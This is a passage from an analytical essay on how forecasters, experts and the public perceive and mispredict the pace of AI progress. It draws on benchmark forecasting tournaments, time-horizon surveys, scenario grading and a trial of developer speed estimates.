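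Engineers who track software speed disagree about less obvious changes. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), annotators largely agreed on 74% of series, but 43.5% of the changes were each marked by only one person. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) reports that some of its eleven annotators marked one or two changes per series and others as many as 14. In 30% of cases, the annotators were unsure or could not tell changes from noise.

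### Reading a single AI release

Public data on AI capabilities over time are sparse and noisy, and lasting changes in the growth rate have been rare in most series. In Massey and Wu's terms, this is a stable system with weak signals, the condition in which people are most prone to overreact to apparent signs of change.

A single release can be weak evidence that the pace of progress has changed, as in the invented index used earlier to estimate detection delays. That index has eight releases a year, errors of 2 points in each score, and a pace that may rise from 8 points a year to 15. If the pace changes once in five years, the chance of a change before any one release is 2.5%, the same as in the most stable games of Massey and Wu's prediction experiment. If a model then scores 4 points above the last one, the expected gain was 1 point at the old pace and 1.9 at the new one, and the error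 in the difference between two scores is about 2.8 points. A 4-point gain is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the new pace as under the old, and it raises the probability that the pace has changed from 2.5% to 3.3%.

Some observers saw GPT-4.5 as the end of scaling and Claude Mythos Preview as a sudden leap. Anthropic's pace had probably increased, but one score was not enough evidence of that at the time.

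The comparison with urns is limited, partly because participants knew q and d, which nobody knows for AI. An analyst with good reason to expect an acceleration may reasonably react strongly to one release. If changes of pace have become common and the data are good, as they may be inside an AI company, system neglect predicts the opposite mistake, and insiders could be too slow to accept that the trend has changed.

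Most of these experiments also tested a sudden change in level. A change in slope starts small, so people may miss it even if they overreact to jumps. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* describes a game by Offerman and colleagues in which players paid into a common fund. Contributions rose by 2.86 when the subsidy for contributing rose quickly, but by only 0.73 when it rose gradually. This evidence is indirect because the game measured what players did rather than what they noticed.

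### Overreacting to one score, underestimating the long run

People tend to underestimate how much exponential growth at a given rate adds up to. The same people can still overreact to a release, because that is a separate mistake about whether the rate has changed.

Suppose the time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months. Four months later, a new model is measured at 30 hours instead of the expected 20, entirely by luck. An observer mistakenly concludes that progress has sped up and expects the horizon to keep growing by 20 hours every four months. Despite believing in faster progress, the observer forecasts a horizon of 150 hours two years after that measurement, less than an eighth of the 1,280 hours that the unchanged trend implies.

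These experiments tested the two mistakes on different people, so nobody knows how often they occur together. There is reason to expect that they do, because underestimating growth can cause false alarms. If the horizon goes 5, 10, 20, 40, someone who extends it in a straight line expects 15 and sees 20, then expects 30 and sees 40. Each result exceeds the forecast by more than the last, which feels like an acceleration even though the doubling time has not changed.

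## Forecasts and surveys compared with what happened

The experiments used invented data with known answers. Forecasts of real AI progress take longer to check, but many can now be compared with what happened, including some by paid forecasters.

A forecast can be too low for at least four reasons. The forecaster may have extended a straight line, expected growth to slow (trend damping), doubted that a benchmark would register what models can do, or extrapolated sensibly but missed a break in the trend. A single number rarely shows which one applies. Forecasts for several dates are more useful because they show the curve the forecaster expected, and written reasons also help.

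### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record at the time was 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the record reached 68%. The forecasters had thought scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, but resistance to deliberately altered images improved more slowly.

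The MATH forecast was much too low, but it was not linear. The forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A straight line through the starting score and their first forecast would reach only about 33% by 2025. They expected the ratio of right to wrong answers to roughly double each year, which is steady logistic growth, but the ratio actually rose about 14-fold in the first year.

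The forecasters missed a jump in the MATH record, which a model called Minerva raised from about 7% to 50%. Its results came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters still deserve some blame for giving such a jump so little probability. Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be, but Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

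The next year's forecasts were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave.

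The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test. Its 169 participants included specialists in the risks under discussion and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to what later happened in AI.

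| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' probabilities implied that, on average, about one of the four outcomes would happen, and the superforecasters' implied fewer than one. All four happened. The same advances in language models led to all of them, so they are not four independent tests.

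The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in some other technologies. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. A general tendency to underestimate fast growth would not produce these overestimates.

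Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favor such rules. The rule's success therefore doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become much better at forecasting benchmarks. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 readers forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

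| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
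| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters had some luck on FrontierMath, because about two-thirds of them answered after the announcement that o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24%.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Others thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Neither reason involves a misunderstanding of exponential growth.

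The revenue forecast is the clearest example of an unforeseen break. Epoch AI notes that the survey's starting figure was out of date, and that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, which splits into two parts:

(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.9

The forecast error has two parts, an outdated baseline and the gap between forecast growth of 3.4-fold and actual growth of 4.8-fold. By Todd's figures, revenue at the leading companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, so the forecasters extended the exponential trend almost exactly, but growth then sped up.

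Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who did also forecast higher benchmark scores, but were no more accurate than the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the new survey closed on January 25 and covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Most of its questions can't be graded until the year ends.

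### Forecasts of the time horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, provides the best evidence of trend damping. In spring 2026 the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long METR's longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20.

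Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians. The doubling times below follow from them.

| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Eight hours | Implied doubling time afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
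| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

None of the groups seems to have assumed that the horizon would keep growing by a constant amount. The survey took place about midway between August 2025, when GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and the end of 2026. If the horizon grew by as much after the survey as it had since GPT-5, it would reach only 2.6 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to the 3.7 hours implied by METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. The faster trend since 2024 gives 10.9 hours.

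Beyond 2026, however, all three groups expected growth to slow sharply. The experts' two medians are consistent only if the doubling time roughly quadruples. The medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no individual held both views, and some people may have doubted that METR could still measure an eight-hour horizon. Still, trend damping would produce this pattern.

The forecasts for 2026 were soon out of date. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so part of the error came from a delay in measurement.

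Cotra made a similar forecast for the 50% horizon in January 2026. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend and raised the result slightly in case the faster recent trend continued. In early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If the horizon was about 40 hours in September and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. Her first forecast was probably too low because she gave the older trend too much weight, and her second may turn out somewhat high.

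Progress in mathematics surprised the panel more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) says that 277 experts were asked the question in August and September 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 14 months later. Assuming the same chance every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 7% for those 14 months. The median expert did think a result by 2040 was more likely than not, but few of the experts can have expected one so soon.

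### Forecasts that expected too much

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its forecasters could check them as events unfolded. They express each result as a pace. If reality takes four months to cover what the scenario covers in three, the pace is 75%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
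|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure is 58% to 66% if one averages the categories of prediction, and 75% to 84% if one averages the individual predictions. Progress on the time horizon was at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace their model implied.

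By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the scenario's biggest error was its prediction about public concern over AI, which had not increased in the survey chosen to measure it. It also finds no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. AI had sped up research less than predicted, partly because the forecasters had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025. The later Q3.5 update put the research speedup about five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters graded their own work in all of these updates, though they published the individual predictions and results.

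Their expectations have changed with the news. In January 2026, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by spring Kokotajlo had moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The forecasts alone don't show whether such changes are overreactions to a few releases, like those in the urn experiments, or sensible responses to better data.

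The AI Digest forecasters expected about three times as much public concern as there was, and Cotra also guessed too high. People who follow AI closely may assume that everyone else will soon notice what they have noticed.

AI revenue has been both higher and lower than people expected. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that annualized AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. In *How did Leo do*, Jamie Harris (2026) called this the essay's clearest miss, because the best figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter fairly replied that this was not so bad, since the prediction was off by less than a factor of two and the deadline had not yet passed.

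AI's progress on practical tasks can lag well behind its progress in mathematics. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and a 20% chance that it could organize a wedding for 100. In August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the wedding was still far off and that it was unclear whether AI could organize the party. AI seemed to have all the necessary capabilities, but she knew of no documented case. By then, AI had earned a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and resolved more than a dozen open research questions.

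She estimated that AI was becoming able to do her ten tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But two AI models helped her grade the tasks, and she notes that she chose easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI.

### The probability of a threefold acceleration

Few surveys have asked directly about a change in the growth rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

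The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that seeing such an AI would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. It may be right, but it is odd that the experts' median hardly moved. With eight people, one or two answers can determine a median.

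The question is easy to misread because growth rates compound. If effective compute normally grows 14-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, tripling the pace means it grows 14³-fold, or about 2,700-fold, a year. Someone who multiplied 14 by 3 would get 42-fold growth, which is only 1.4 times the normal pace.

METR's summary also describes the threshold as three years of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, in one year. If AI progress sped up in 2024, this threshold is higher than three times the pace of 2018 to 2024. METR saw signs in the written answers that participants interpreted the concepts differently. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superforecasters were divided.

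Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about consequences. Both groups estimated the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. Superforecasters gave every such event a chance below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

A related panel question also caused confusion. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" does not necessarily think rapid progress has a 30% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, also objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank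 the institute for correcting how it described the results.

### The plateaus of 2024 and 2025

Many people thought AI progress had stalled in late 2024. According to the Obsolete Newsletter's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever*, the day after OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, headlines in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested a slowdown. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year.

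Pessimists who saw a plateau in early 2024, after the lull that followed GPT-3.5, were reading the data correctly. OpenAI's pretraining loss was still nearly flat at the end of that year, but by then index scores and time horizons were climbing quickly. People who judged AI progress as a whole by pretraining missed the acceleration.

The time horizon was still growing when the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived talk of a plateau. Bengio and colleagues note that it had grown from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August, which means it doubled about every four months. That matches the faster trend METR had suggested for the period since 2024.

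Frequent releases may have made the progress harder to see. GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's, but only about 1.5 times that of the best models from the spring. A user who had tried every model along the way saw the 25-fold increase in smaller steps. The name GPT-5 may also have led people to expect as large an improvement as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

A trend can also continue unchanged and still disappoint someone who hoped it would speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028 because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible. This update is reasonable and does not imply a plateau.

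Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that the next models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, were well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded those raised expectations. It puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. METR's new tasks, which made recent growth look steeper, may account for some of the difference from the view in August.

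### Why most users can't see progress on expert tasks

Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails learns little about how well it can prove theorems. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy questions right, and an upgrade raises its accuracy on hard questions from 10% to 80%. The table shows what two users would notice.

| | Casual user | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are hard | 2% | 50% |
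| Right answers before the upgrade | 95.3% | 53.5% |
| Right answers after the upgrade | 96.7% | 88.5% |

The casual user would need hundreds of questions to notice the change. The researcher would probably notice within a day.

Even people who ask hard questions may be unable to judge the answers. For example, a correct proof and a plausible wrong one look much the same to someone without the training. But everyone can spot silly mistakes. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that chatbots were still miscounting the letters in "strawberry" while o3 was beating specialists on science questions in their own fields.

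Some of the progress may also be absent from everyday work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* emphasizes how tidy METR's original tasks were. METR scored their messiness from 0 to 16, and the longer tasks averaged 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Real jobs involve colleagues, missing information and goals that nobody has fully spelled out. A user who sees little improvement at such work may be judging it correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that models have not improved at anything.

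### What people say about the pace

Opinion surveys show more about how people feel about the pace of AI progress than about whether they have noticed it change. In October 2026 the polling center AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People can think this whether progress is speeding up, steady or slowing down, because "too fast" compares the pace with what they want.

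Panels that question the same people more than once come closer to measuring perception. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

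So the forecasters either noticed something during those nine months that the public mostly didn't, or gave it more weight than the public did. The survey can't show whether the forecasters perceived faster progress, because a person may raise an estimate of AI's impact due to growing investment or new uses while believing that capabilities are improving at the same rate.

Researchers who work with the same data also disagree in their forecasts. When a reporter asked METR's staff in 2026 how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin that year, the answers published in The Indian Express ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

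### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge AI's effect even on their own work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the developers estimated that the tools had cut their time by about 20%.

The tools have since improved. The Indian Express reports that METR later estimated a real speedup of about 20%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 4% to 20% and says METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

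The trial suggests caution about staff surveys at AI companies, but a biased survey can still show change if the bias stays the same. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes this argument about Anthropic, where employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The speedup above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, more than three doublings, and the update argues that this growth is real unless the bias was increasing.

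Even a constant bias can make the gain's growth rate impossible to calculate, depending on the form of the bias. If people always report double the true gain (the speedup factor minus 1), the number of doublings is still correct. But METR's developers overstated their whole speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both of Anthropic's figures by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7, which would mean that AI was slowing people down at the start of the period. The gain would then start below zero and have no doubling time. The direction of change would still be clear, because coding would have sped up more than threefold in seven months.
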